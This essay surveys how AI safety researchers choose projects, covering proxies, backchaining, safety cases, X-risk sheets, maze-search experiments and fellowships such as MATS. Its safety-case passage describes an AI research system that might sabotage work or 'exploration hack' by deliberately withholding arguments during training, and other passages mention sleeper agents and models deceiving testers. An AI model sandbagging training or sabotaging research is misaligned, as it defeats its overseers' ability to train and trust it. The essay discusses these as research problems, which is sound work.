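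These precautions work best when researchers can compare the proxy with something closer to the goal. If a lie detector gets better at catching the lies its makers used to develop it, but not lies another team collected, they know something has gone wrong. If it gets better at catching both, it may still fail on a future model that lies in a way nobody has seen. Asking hard questions about the task makes researchers more likely to consider this possibility, but doesn't tell them whether the detector will fail.

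*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more strongly that people can't pursue understanding and a score side by side, because they end up putting the score first. Its example is tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Such a tool may describe thoughts that the model never had, and its users can't trace which part of the activity led to the description. The essay concludes that researchers should commit to one aim or the other. This seems too strong, since a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one experiment that the team admires, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and colleagues had to discover it. But people who compete at that task can also learn tricks that only work on models with planted goals, so the objection still partly holds.

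### Starting from an experiment instead

Ethan Perez, who leads research at Anthropic, says in the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects* that he sometimes starts from a problem and looks for an approach. Other times, he notices that a technique seems to be working and pursues it with only a rough idea of what it might be good for. He often works out the theory of change during the project.

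He can do this because his experiments are short. For example, he once woke up wondering how a model would answer a question about its own situation, so he asked it. If a direction turns out not to matter, he may have lost a couple of hours. He writes up a day's results with a note on why they might be important, sends the write-up to people inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. He is wary of any project in which a single experiment takes more than a day, and more so if the first result would take a month.

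For larger projects, he writes two pages on the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He says the most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. Two pages are enough to test whether a project aims at something important, and a newcomer could write them before learning to run experiments quickly.

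One critic called Perez's approach a recipe for mediocre projects. The critic argued that someone who does whatever seems quick and pays attention to what other people talk about will publish papers, but that someone else would probably have done much the same work. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks several existing lines of work are promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agrees that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing ideas are poor.

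Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the field lacks good ideas or people to carry them out. Perez says that junior researchers will probably do worse with his most experimental style unless a mentor can tell them whether their direction makes sense. He also says that some questions need thought. Before the project on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of model they should build.

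### Backchaining a whole plan

Orthogonal, a small research organisation, wanted a complete plan, whereas most researchers who work backwards are satisfied with one story about how their project could help. Orthogonal started from an at least remotely plausible story of how the world survives advanced AI and asked what such a story would need. It concluded that the story would need a goal written entirely in mathematics that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and an AI designed to take in and pursue such a goal. It then set out to develop both.

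This approach is attractive because all the research has a place in the plan. Orthogonal thinks that people who don't backchain waste time on confused questions, such as what GPT-4 "wants". But the plan needs both pieces before someone else builds a dangerous AI. Orthogonal suggested that large AI companies might eventually join the effort, but still expected the plan to succeed in fewer than half of possible futures, perhaps fewer than a tenth. It went ahead because it thought the other plans were worse.

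The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works backwards from a complete argument, but it expects other people to fill most of the gaps. It uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used them. *Safety cases at AISI* explains that the institute sketches safety cases for AI models that don't exist yet, partly to find out where more research is needed. It starts with the claim that a system is safe, asks what would have to be true for that to follow, and repeats the question until it reaches a claim that nobody can currently support, which becomes a research problem.

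Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win over the human judge. To call the system safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

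1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to disaster.

The researchers can address the last claim by choosing a setting where no single mistake can do much damage. They imagine a copy of the system working for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre.

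The first claim is harder to defend. A model might deliberately avoid certain good arguments in training, so that training never rewards them and people never discover them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody currently knows how to rule it out reliably. But it is a much narrower problem than "make AI safe". UK AISI suggests, for example, deliberately training models to exploration hack and looking for ways to stop them. Researchers could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

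The second claim can fail when an argument is false but so complicated that neither debater can find the mistake in a reasonable time. A mathematician can look for rules of debate under which such arguments don't help a debater win, while someone else checks whether such arguments occur in real debates between AI systems. Neither researcher needs to understand the rest of the safety case. The institute thinks there are enough problems like this for ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

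This divides up the work of backchaining. The institute worries that researchers otherwise drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to make progress on, as in streetlighting. Few complexity theorists will spend months studying AI risk before they choose a problem, but some may take one from a list that explains what each problem is for. UK AISI has since turned its list into a funding programme, the Alignment Project, whose backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

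Anyone who takes a problem from the list also accepts the institute's judgement about which argument to start from. The institute acknowledges that many of the problems are about debate and related methods, and it invites proposals on other subjects. If debate turns out not to work, some of this work will lose much of its value, although a way to stop models from holding back in training would be useful with other methods too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed from safety assurance, the discipline that safety cases come from. If the sketch omits a claim, that claim won't become a research problem, however carefully people work on the rest.

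### X-risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that every researcher do some of this reasoning in writing, by attaching a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet to their papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Researchers answer fifteen questions, including how their work is meant to reduce the risk, which dangers it affects directly or indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also have to say how it might make things worse, for instance by making AI more capable.

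Hendrycks and Mazeika include the questions about indirect effects because they don't think every useful project has a clear link to preventing one particular disaster. Work that makes safety features cheaper, or makes AI developers take safety more seriously, may help in many small ways.

The sheets got some early use. *X-Risk Analysis* itself included completed sheets for five papers, and *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) had one in its appendix. That year, Dan H announced a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, with $50,000 in prizes for researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk. The sheets don't seem to have since become a normal part of AI papers.

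The forecasting paper shows what can go wrong. According to its sheet, better forecasts could improve institutions' decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so make countries less likely to rush to turn AI into weapons. One sceptic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, and left because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. The sceptic said that at this level of abstraction, you could argue that almost any AI paper helps. The sceptic compared the sheets to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before the deadline so they can run a study they have already planned.

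A colleague of Hendrycks answered that the researchers would have told funders their work was relevant to safety even without a sheet, and that a sheet at least gives people a written claim to challenge. That is fair, but the sheet only helps if somebody reads it and is prepared to turn the project down.

### Stories invented afterwards

A researcher can also fool herself this way without a form to fill in. She likes a project, starts it, and thinks of a theory of change when someone asks for one. The theory may be true, since writing an argument late doesn't make it less valid. But she would probably have found one whether or not the project was any good.

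Suppose that 20 percent of the projects people are drawn to are useful, and that people can find a plausible story of how the project helps for 95 percent of the useful ones. If they can also find one for 80 percent of the useless ones, a project with a plausible story has about a 23 percent chance of being useful, barely above the original 20 percent. If they are stricter and find one for only 20 percent of the useless ones, the chance rises to about 54 percent. So the exercise is informative only if people sometimes conclude that their project doesn't help.

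She can check her own record for this. If she has written ten theories of change and all ten supported what she already wanted to do, she is probably not learning much from them. It is also a bad sign if a friend refutes her reason for the project and by the next morning she has found a new reason without changing the project.

She can also check what else the story would justify. "Better forecasts improve decisions" is also a reason to work on economic statistics, or to teach politicians probability. If her story supports many other projects just as well, it can't be why she chose this one. She could also describe the problem to a colleague without mentioning the project, and ask what the colleague would do about it. The colleague doesn't need to suggest the same project. But if the colleague is then shown the project and can't see how it relates to the problem, she probably chose the project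 first and came up with the story afterwards.

The most reliable check is one the researcher sets up before the project starts. She writes down the weakest link in her theory of change and which findings would make her give up, such as that no AI company would use the result or that a much simpler method works as well. She then gives the note to someone who will ask her about it in a month.

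## When does working backwards mislead?

Someone can work backwards with no favourite project in mind and still choose a poor one. Her goal may be so distant that she can't tell which of many routes will reach it. Or the most valuable work may be research whose uses nobody can name until someone has done it.

### Too many routes

A chess player can work backwards when checkmate is two or three moves away. At the start of a game, it would be absurd for her to decide to win with a king and a rook at the left edge of the board, and then work out how to get there. A player has about 30 legal moves at a typical turn, so a vast number of possible games end in checkmate, and she has no reason to aim for that particular ending. Even masters don't look very far ahead; *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) describes research in which neither masters nor novices searched more than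 five moves deep.

The number of possible routes grows quickly as you work back from the goal. If every step could come about in ten ways, there are ten routes one step back, a thousand three steps back and a million six steps back. A planner who traces a single six-step chain has picked one of the million. If she chose wrongly near the goal, the rest of the chain is useless.

One critic of backchaining gives the example of the Imperial Japanese Navy. Before the Second World War, its strategists expected a war with the United States to end in one great battle between the fleets, as their war with Russia had at Tsushima in 1905. They planned backwards from that battle, down to the types of ship they should build. They mainly wanted submarines to weaken the American fleet beforehand, so they neglected attacks on American supply ships and protected their own poorly. The United States began the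 war with similar ideas, but after its losses at Pearl Harbor it had to find another strategy. It advanced from island to island, gaining small advantages without depending on any one battle.

The example is weaker evidence against working backwards than it appears. The United States had far more industry and might have won however Japan planned. Japan's planners also had only four ways to keep their empire, few enough to consider one at a time: they could persuade the Western powers not to intervene, deter them, beat them on land, or control the sea. If Japan could win only a short war, planning for a decisive battle may have been right. Its neglect of supply ships looks more like a failure to imagine other ways of losing, and people who plan forwards can make that mistake too.

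A distant goal is manageable if the routes to it fall into a few groups that call for different actions. The routes to checkmate in chess don't. A player can group all the checkmates in which she has more pieces than her opponent, but from that she learns only to take pieces and avoid losing her own. AI safety is somewhere in between. The first split, between building advanced AI safely and not building it, is easy enough, but each of those routes divides again, and after a few more steps a newcomer can only guess.

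### Building general advantage

Chess players first build up advantages that would help in many endings, by winning material, placing their pieces well and keeping the king safe. They plan a particular checkmate only once they are ahead. Someone in AI safety could likewise learn useful skills, save money, get to know people in government and study how AI systems work before choosing a specific goal.

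Suppose an activist who wants fewer wars builds an organisation to cut the American defence budget, then learns that diplomacy would prevent more of them. Her staff, donors and contacts are all suited to the budget campaign. Her early steps, such as learning how Congress works, kept her options open because they would have helped with either aim.

It is hard to know what counts as an advantage. Chess players have learned this from an enormous number of games. Chi and colleagues describe an experiment in which masters could reproduce a position far better than novices after looking at it for five seconds. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the masters did as badly as everyone else. Their skill depended on having seen similar positions, and nobody has experience with the arrival of superhuman AI.

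Ordinary ideas about what gives an advantage can be wrong even in war, which people have studied for millennia. North Vietnam and its allies lost the Tet Offensive of 1968 militarily, so a general trying to build up his strength would have advised against it. But the offensive turned many Americans against the war. Someone in Washington who had worked backwards from "how could we lose?" might have listed the loss of public support and asked what could cause it.

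General advantage can harm AI safety as well as help it. An engineer who learns to train large models can use that skill to make them safer or more capable, and she will get more job offers for making them more capable.

People who defend backchaining therefore usually combine it with other methods. One is to plan on several time scales. The founder of a software company might want to sell it one day, which requires a new version this year, which requires fixing a bug this week, which requires writing a few lines of code today. She works backwards at each level, but doesn't plan the individual lines of next year's version. Another method is to consider several scenarios and prefer actions that help in more than one.

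Planners can also work from both ends. With ten options at each step and six steps to go, a search from one end may have to cover a million routes. Two searches of three steps each, one forwards and one backwards, cover about a thousand routes each, or 2,000 in total. This works for a computer looking for a path through a network because it can check whether the two searches have reached the same point. A researcher may not be able to check this. She might work backwards to "a way to detect lies in very capable models" and forwards to "a way to detect lies in today's models" without knowing whether the method for today's models would work on very capable ones.

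### Breakthroughs nobody planned

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its method for choosing projects, a researcher commented that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. The researcher thinks major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to state a theory of change in advance for the most important ones. On this view, Newton or Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had to do so before thinking of the theory and could consider only plans that would work within ten years.

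This is a good reason not to demand a detailed theory of change from every scientist. It is a weaker reason to drop theories of change altogether, because the critic picked two of the most successful scientists in history, and plenty of other people followed their curiosity and found little. A funder could reasonably support a thousand curious researchers in the hope that one makes a great discovery, but that is itself a theory of change for the whole group. The funder can use it to decide what to check, such as whether the researchers are studying different things.

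Another commenter objected that curiosity drove most AI research until recently, so it helped create the danger. The critic replied that early AI researchers wanted to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and tried to raise scores on measurable tasks. The critic admitted that it is easy to find support for such a story in hindsight.

A defender of the team's approach replied that the vast majority of progress, including much of what people normally call science, comes from incremental improvements. For instance, monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that it would be enough. The critic then distinguished engineering, which makes models safer without explaining much, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise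 before they had to rely on it. The critic wants more science and worries that engineering projects will drift. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could turn into a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians.

The two also disagreed about whether partial progress helps. The critic puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent, and the defender found that hard to reconcile with the critic's low opinion of engineering. Suppose some work multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5. That raises a 50 percent chance to 60 percent, but a 1 percent chance only to about 1.5 percent. So someone who thinks the outcome is in real doubt should expect many modest improvements to be worth making.

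This argument would fail if the world were either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, without anyone knowing which, because modest improvements would then achieve little. It would also fail if people couldn't tell which changes are improvements. The critic seems closer to the second view, and is unsure whether testing models for danger or most policy work does more good than harm. Only interpretability and the mathematical theory of agents seem robustly good to the critic. The defender thinks any part of the field, including the science, has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but that the total effect is clearly positive.

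If the critic is right, a chain of reasoning from a project to a safer world deserves little trust, because one of its steps might have the opposite of the expected effect. Trying to understand AI then looks like a safer choice. Researchers who want to explain a model completely can also argue that they might notice a danger nobody had thought to test for. Google DeepMind's team considers a complete explanation still far out of reach, but it doesn't say that others should stop pursuing one, and it leaves room for curiosity in its own exploratory projects.

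### Filling in the map

A former mathematician who now writes about alignment has a related objection. He was responding to somebody who had spent weeks looking for a plan that covered the whole problem of AI safety and had found none that was very plausible. He thinks a complete plan is the wrong thing to look for, because nobody knows what very advanced AI will look like, how it will go wrong, or what researchers will understand by then. He compares the situation to a map with large blank areas, where anyone who draws a route now has to keep to the parts already filled in.

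If he is right, planning can cause the streetlighting that critics of haste hope it will cure. For example, someone who planned all alignment research around the AI systems of 2015 would probably have left out methods for reading a model's written reasoning. The mathematician would prefer people to sketch several rough pictures of the future, think about how AI will fit in with government and industry, and do research that fills the gaps in those pictures. He still thinks some research is too abstract to matter in any realistic future.

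Some people concluded from the exercise of solving Baba Is You levels in one attempt that alignment researchers should practise until they are better at it. He concluded instead that people should do everything they can to avoid having only one attempt at a complicated problem.

The person who devised the exercise replied that real plans won't play out as written, but that most people in the field hardly plan this way at all. He plans the current round of work in detail, up to the point where he expects to have learned something and to reconsider. Beyond that, he plans as concretely as he can to the end of the research programme, then pictures how the results would help the world. He wants to work backwards from a key problem and also forwards through nearby goals that give him reasonable feedback. He thinks theorists should be scared because they seldom find out that they are wrong, and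 experimenters should be scared because their quick results may not apply to superintelligent systems and may help make AI more capable.

The mathematician said they largely agreed. He recalled that in school chess tournaments, players had to plan entirely in their heads, because anyone who touched a piece had to move it. In friendly games, strong players move the pieces back and forth to show each other what might happen. Experiments can let researchers do something similar.

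They would probably still disagree about some projects. Suppose a researcher wants to measure creativity in image-generating models. The mathematician would be content if the researcher was likely to learn something new about how AI works, and wouldn't ask her how that would save the world. The other man would want at least a rough explanation of how her results could help with one of the hard problems.

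### Robots in a maze

Experiments suggest that aiming at a goal can prevent people, or at least algorithms, from reaching it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm tests many networks, keeps those with the best scores, copies them with slight changes, and repeats. In the usual version, a network scored well if its robot finished close to the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, gave high scores to networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had, regardless of where the exit was. As a check, they also ran a version that assigned scores at random.

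| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved when rewarding novelty | Solved when rewarding closeness to the exit | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the usual method about 56,000. In the hard maze, several dead ends came close to the exit, and robots had to move away from the exit to get around them. Robots in the dead ends scored well, so the usual method kept copying them. Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while searching for the exit never solved it.

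*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious a goal is, the less you learn from how close you seem to be. In another of Stanley's examples, people bred pictures on a computer by repeatedly choosing ones they found interesting, and one result looked like a skull. An algorithm set to breed the skull deliberately still did terribly after 30,000 generations, because the skull's ancestors hadn't looked like skulls.

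A search can also get around a dead end without giving up its goal. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) kept the goal but divided the maze into regions and measured progress separately in each. Their algorithm put the regions in a random order and filtered the robots by their performance in each region in turn. A robot that did well in one difficult region could therefore survive even if it finished far from the exit. Over ten runs, this method found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a well-known method designed to preserve variety. Boldi and colleagues didn't report a direct comparison with novelty search. They got a similar result on the task of moving a knight over a chessboard so that it visits every square exactly once, where a path that covers 63 squares may not help in finding one that covers all 64.

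None of these algorithms starts at the exit and works out which corridor leads to it, as somebody backchaining would. The unsuccessful ones moved towards whatever looked closest to the goal, so the experiments are mainly a warning about proxies. A team that improves a safety score every month may be in a dead end, like a robot that is near the exit but on the wrong side of a wall.

The success of novelty search doesn't carry over very well to AI safety either. In the hard maze, it needed about 35,000 attempts on average, and each failed attempt used very little computing time. AI safety researchers can't try nearly that many projects. The algorithm also checked after every attempt whether a robot had reached the exit, while people who work on AI safety may never find out whether a project helped. And novelty search mostly failed once Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, because robots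 could then find endless new places to go outside the maze. A researcher who just looks for something nobody has done also has endless options, and most of them have nothing to do with AI risk. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for a goal.

### How experts solve physics problems

Psychologists have studied whether people solve problems by working forwards or backwards. Suppose a car starts from rest and speeds up by 2 metres per second every second, and a student has to find how far it goes in 5 seconds. Working backwards, she starts from the distance, which is the average speed times the time. She doesn't know the average speed, so she looks for an equation and finds that it is half the final speed. She doesn't know that either, so she works it out from the acceleration. Working forwards, she calculates the final speed (10 metres per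 second), then the average speed (5), then the distance (25 metres).

Chi and colleagues report that novices tend to work backwards and experts forwards. The main study behind this, by Simon and Simon in 1978, compared one expert with one novice and found that the expert was about four times as fast. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, wrote two computer programs, one to imitate more competent people and one to imitate less competent people. The programs differed partly in how they chose physics principles, and they accounted well for the order in which people applied them.

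Both beginners and experts work backwards. Experts can work forwards on familiar problems because they have solved hundreds like them and recognise which calculation will be useful. Chi and colleagues note that experts go back to planning from the goal when the problems get harder. The direction also depends on the subject. Trafton and Reiser describe earlier studies in which novices learning the programming language LISP tended to work forwards, from the data they had towards the result they wanted. Nobody in AI safety is an expert in the relevant sense, because nobody has yet made a superhuman AI system safe.

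Research on learning is more useful to newcomers. The psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues gave students physics problems that asked for a particular quantity, and the students solved them by working backwards. Some students then got problems that asked them to calculate whatever they could. When everyone returned to the original type of problem, only the students who had worked without a specific goal had switched to working forwards, as experts do. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) suggests this is because people who keep comparing where they are with where they want to be use up a lot of their mental capacity, and have less left for learning how that type of problem works.

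This suggests that a newcomer might learn more from a few weeks of experimenting on a model than from a project in which every step has to serve a distant goal. But a physics student who calculates whatever she can is bound to produce something correct, and most of the few quantities in her problem are relevant. A newcomer exploring a language model has no such guarantee, and could spend those weeks learning about quirks that disappear in the next version.

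### Working from stories of failure

People can work backwards from a disaster instead of from success. *Defusing AGI Danger* introduces this idea with the example of a bomb about to go off near some people. Someone working backwards from a good outcome may think that she needs to defuse the bomb, that this requires learning about bombs, and that she should therefore take a class. But she has no time for a class, and she has settled on only one way to prevent the disaster.

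Suppose she asks instead why the bomb will hurt people. The timer will reach zero and close a circuit, current will flow into the explosive, and the explosion will throw out bits of metal. The metal will hit people because they are close by and nothing is in the way. She only has to prevent one of these steps, so she can move the people away or put something solid in front of them.

The essay applies this to a four-step argument that advanced AI will end badly:

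1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will pursue large, long-term goals.
3. The goals won't be the ones people wanted.
4. The systems will end up in control of humanity's future.

According to the essay, the first step is very hard to prevent because there is so much money in building such systems, and the second is the least certain. The next question is therefore why an AI system would pursue large goals at all. One answer is that training rewards systems for getting tasks done, and having goals helps with many tasks. That leads to research questions, such as which tasks an AI system can do well without pursuing goals.

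A plan for success works only if every step does, but people can prevent a story of failure from coming true by breaking any one of its steps. Suppose a failure story has five steps and people have an independent 20 percent chance of breaking each. Then they have a 67 percent chance of breaking at least one. But if there are ten separate stories like this, any of which would be fatal, the chance of preventing all ten is only about 2 percent.

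Working backwards suits people who think AI will probably go well unless something specific goes wrong. Someone who expects disaster by default won't gain much confidence from it. The essay compares this person to someone who hears that a 1,000-line program has a bug, checks the first ten lines and finds nothing wrong. People can also waste time on a false story, for instance by guarding against an AI system that rewrites its own code when the real danger lies elsewhere.

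Stories of failure are a useful addition to ordinary backchaining because they are often more specific than stories of success. People can give a much more detailed account of how a model might deceive its testers than of a world in which AI has gone well.

### When working backwards helps

According to *Why people predict backward or forward*, working backwards takes fewer predictions when each event can lead to many others, and working forwards takes fewer when many different events lead to the same few outcomes. For example, a maze on paper with many dead ends and only one route to the exit is quicker to solve from the exit, because most of the wrong turnings are on the way in. The essay reports six studies in which people learned which emojis on a screen tended to lead to which others, and then had to choose actions that would lead to a valuable one. They tended to plan in whichever direction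 took fewer predictions.

A newcomer to AI safety could start hundreds of projects, and AI could go well in a great many ways. But a narrower goal, such as getting a particular AI company to publish its safety tests before each release, has fewer routes to it. Only a few managers can decide to publish the tests, and only a few regulators or big customers can force them to. The newcomer can list these people, find out what each of them wants, and learn within months whether she was right. She can therefore work backwards from this goal quite reliably, though she still needs a separate reason to think that publishing the tests would make anyone safer.

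A researcher should also check her chain in the forward direction, because a step that usually comes before success may rarely lead to it. Suppose that 9 of the last 10 safety laws followed a petition, but that people organised 1,000 petitions in the same period. A petition looks almost essential to someone who studies only the laws, yet fewer than one in a hundred petitions led to a law. Similarly, somebody who wants to be president and studies the careers of past presidents would find many former senators and governors, even though most senators and governors never become president.

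If the goal is too broad to work backwards from it all the way to a project, a researcher can stop when she no longer has a good reason to prefer one step to another, and then look for something that several of the possible routes need. For instance, she may not be able to tell whether companies, regulators or an international treaty will hold back a dangerous model. All of them would need a test that a model can't pass by recognising that it is being tested, so she could work on that.

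## Do people join fellowships before they know enough to choose a project?

Many newcomers join a fellowship and choose among the projects its mentors offer, rather than working backwards to a project of their own. They often do this before they understand the problem very well. Fellowships accept such people on purpose, because teaching them is part of what a fellowship is for. The value of joining this early depends on whether fellows learn to judge projects while they are there, and on what they would have done otherwise.

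### How the programmes work

The best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). Its *Frequently asked questions* describe a full-time, 12-week programme in Berkeley or London, open to people with no experience in AI safety. Applicants choose among streams, each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors. Fellows normally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80 percent of these applications. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

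About a third of applicants got into MATS in 2022. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Several hundred people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

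Other programmes differ mostly in how much time they take and how selective they are. SPAR is remote and part-time, offers no stipend, and took about 300 people in one batch in 2025. LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams that write a paper under a supervisor. Anthropic Fellows work full-time for several months with mentors from the company. There are similar fellowships for AI policy.

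In spring 2026, the organisers of a new programme for non-researchers estimated that about 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They gave no breakdown by programme, but the total is plausible, since SPAR takes hundreds of people at a time and MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. People often do several programmes one after another, so the number of different people may be quite a bit smaller. It is still a lot for a field that they estimate has only a few thousand researchers.

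### Who picks the project?

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked how much mentors influenced the choice of project. Most often, the mentor shaped the fellow's project. Some mentors had more influence and assigned a topic or presented a list of topics. More recently, MATS's *Summer 2026* describes fellows and mentors developing the research together, with fellows becoming more independent over time.

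So a lot depends on who chooses the mentors. When MATS considers a mentor, it asks how much the person's agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it might open up a new approach. It deliberately supports a variety of agendas because it expects some to fail. It also worries about its influence on the field, since it had about 60 fellows that winter in a field of only about 500 technical researchers. More than half of the final presentations involved interpretability, and MATS decided to reduce interpretability's share. A year later, MATS had advisers rate prospective mentors.

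A fellow who inherits a mentor's agenda is therefore working on something several people have thought about, which is often better than what she would have chosen alone. One fellow said their mentor's advice on research directions was consistently good and that they would have done far less valuable work without it. Another had a mentor who just wanted them to code and not think about high-level questions. Both may have written good papers, but the second probably learned less about how to choose the next project.

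### Pressure to finish a paper

Critics object to the format as well as to the mentors. A fellow has about three months, must present something at the end, and usually needs a publication to get her next job. A problem that takes two months of reading before the first experiment doesn't fit that schedule. Her mentor can offer a project that does, so she has good reason to take it.

Rocket and colleagues give some support for this. At the end of the winter programme, over 60 percent of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. That share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen in the previous cohort. MATS thought this was because fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. That was probably good for their careers. But a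 newcomer who is learning about the problem should sometimes find out that her project won't help with it, and then she should change direction.

MATS also judges itself partly by publications. It advertises more than 215, with over 17,000 citations. In a review of a 2024 extension, MATS reported under "research success" that 75 percent of fellows had published results in some form, including blog posts and code.

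One mentor who looked at a recent cohort's posters thought most of the projects were fairly shallow. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but he saw few projects that were even heading that way. He spent his own three-month AI safety internship, in 2017, sitting around and thinking. It produced some blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, though he believes it led him to think more deeply afterwards. He says that even when mentors want fellows to think, fellows' careers benefit more from work that others can easily evaluate. For his latest group, he picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing much.

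A mentor can remove some of the pressure this way, but applicants first have to find one who will. One applicant with no technical background wanted to spend the time thinking, writing and being challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. They found that most mentors wanted someone to test a specific hypothesis.

### The dispute over MATS

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that MATS pushes people towards streetlighting unless they have some special ability to resist. He was disagreeing with someone who said that a physicist considering the programme had little to lose, because even a useless MATS project would be a chance to argue with people about the field's problems, and the physicist could stop doing that kind of work afterwards. Benson-Tilsen replied that the project would use up motivation and hope that could have gone into real research. It would also put the physicist among people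 who work on tractable problems, and their influence would continue after the programme.

He would rather give such a person about $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch. He says each newcomer has something like a lottery ticket, a small chance of thinking in a way that leads to an understanding of powerful minds. In MATS, they would instead worry about extensions, grant applications and which organisation to apply to.

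A member of MATS's staff disagreed about the programme's value, because he thinks new researchers benefit enormously from good mentors and from peers who try to find flaws in their ideas. This seems right for many people, since someone working alone can spend a year on an idea that a colleague could refute in an afternoon. But he agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and he wanted to find unconditional funding for some of them to explore for a year or two.

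In early 2024, 42 fellows applied to an outside fund to pay for their extensions, and 30 succeeded. MATS now arranges the money itself, but fellows still need a strong project to get an extension, so they can't spend the first three months only thinking unless their mentor supports it.

Another critic, who hires for an organisation in the field, said that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain at the end of MATS why AI might be an existential risk. The staff member said his own experience contradicted this. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, but he thought that was good. Many mentors want people who can run experiments well, and believe fellows can learn strategy on the job. The critic answered that even mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Neither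 had tested what fellows know, so an outsider can't tell much from this exchange except that they want MATS to produce different kinds of people.

### A theory of change, five weeks in

MATS does require fellows to think about why their project matters. In the winter of 2023–24, every fellow had to write a research plan that covered the threat they wanted to address, a theory of change, and a plan for the project. Ten former fellows graded the plans.

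| Part of the plan | Median score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 15 | 20 |
| Theory of change | 32 | 40 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 32 | 40 |

The median score for the whole plan was 76 out of 100, and Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan effectively. That doesn't mean the fellows had chosen their projects well, because the plan was due halfway through a ten-week programme, after about five weeks of work on the project. A fellow who discovered then that her theory of change didn't work would have had five weeks to start again, so she was more likely to make the best case she could for what she was already doing. Many fellows also reused parts of the plan to apply for funding, which gave them another reason to make it persuasive. However, the instructions from MATS ask fellows to justify the choice they made with their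 mentor, and one purpose of the exercise is to make them examine their theory of change critically.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the plan scores in three later cohorts with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would mean that graders and mentors ranked the fellows in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Plan scores also had almost no correlation with the number of papers fellows later published (between −0.04 and 0.04).

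This could mean that the scores are mostly noise, or that graders were looking for something mentors pay little attention to, such as whether the project would reduce risk. If publications are a poor guide to whether research helps, as the critics believe, fellows with better theories of change wouldn't necessarily publish more. MATS decided that the plans were still worth keeping because they make fellows think, but that it shouldn't use the scores to judge how well fellows had done.

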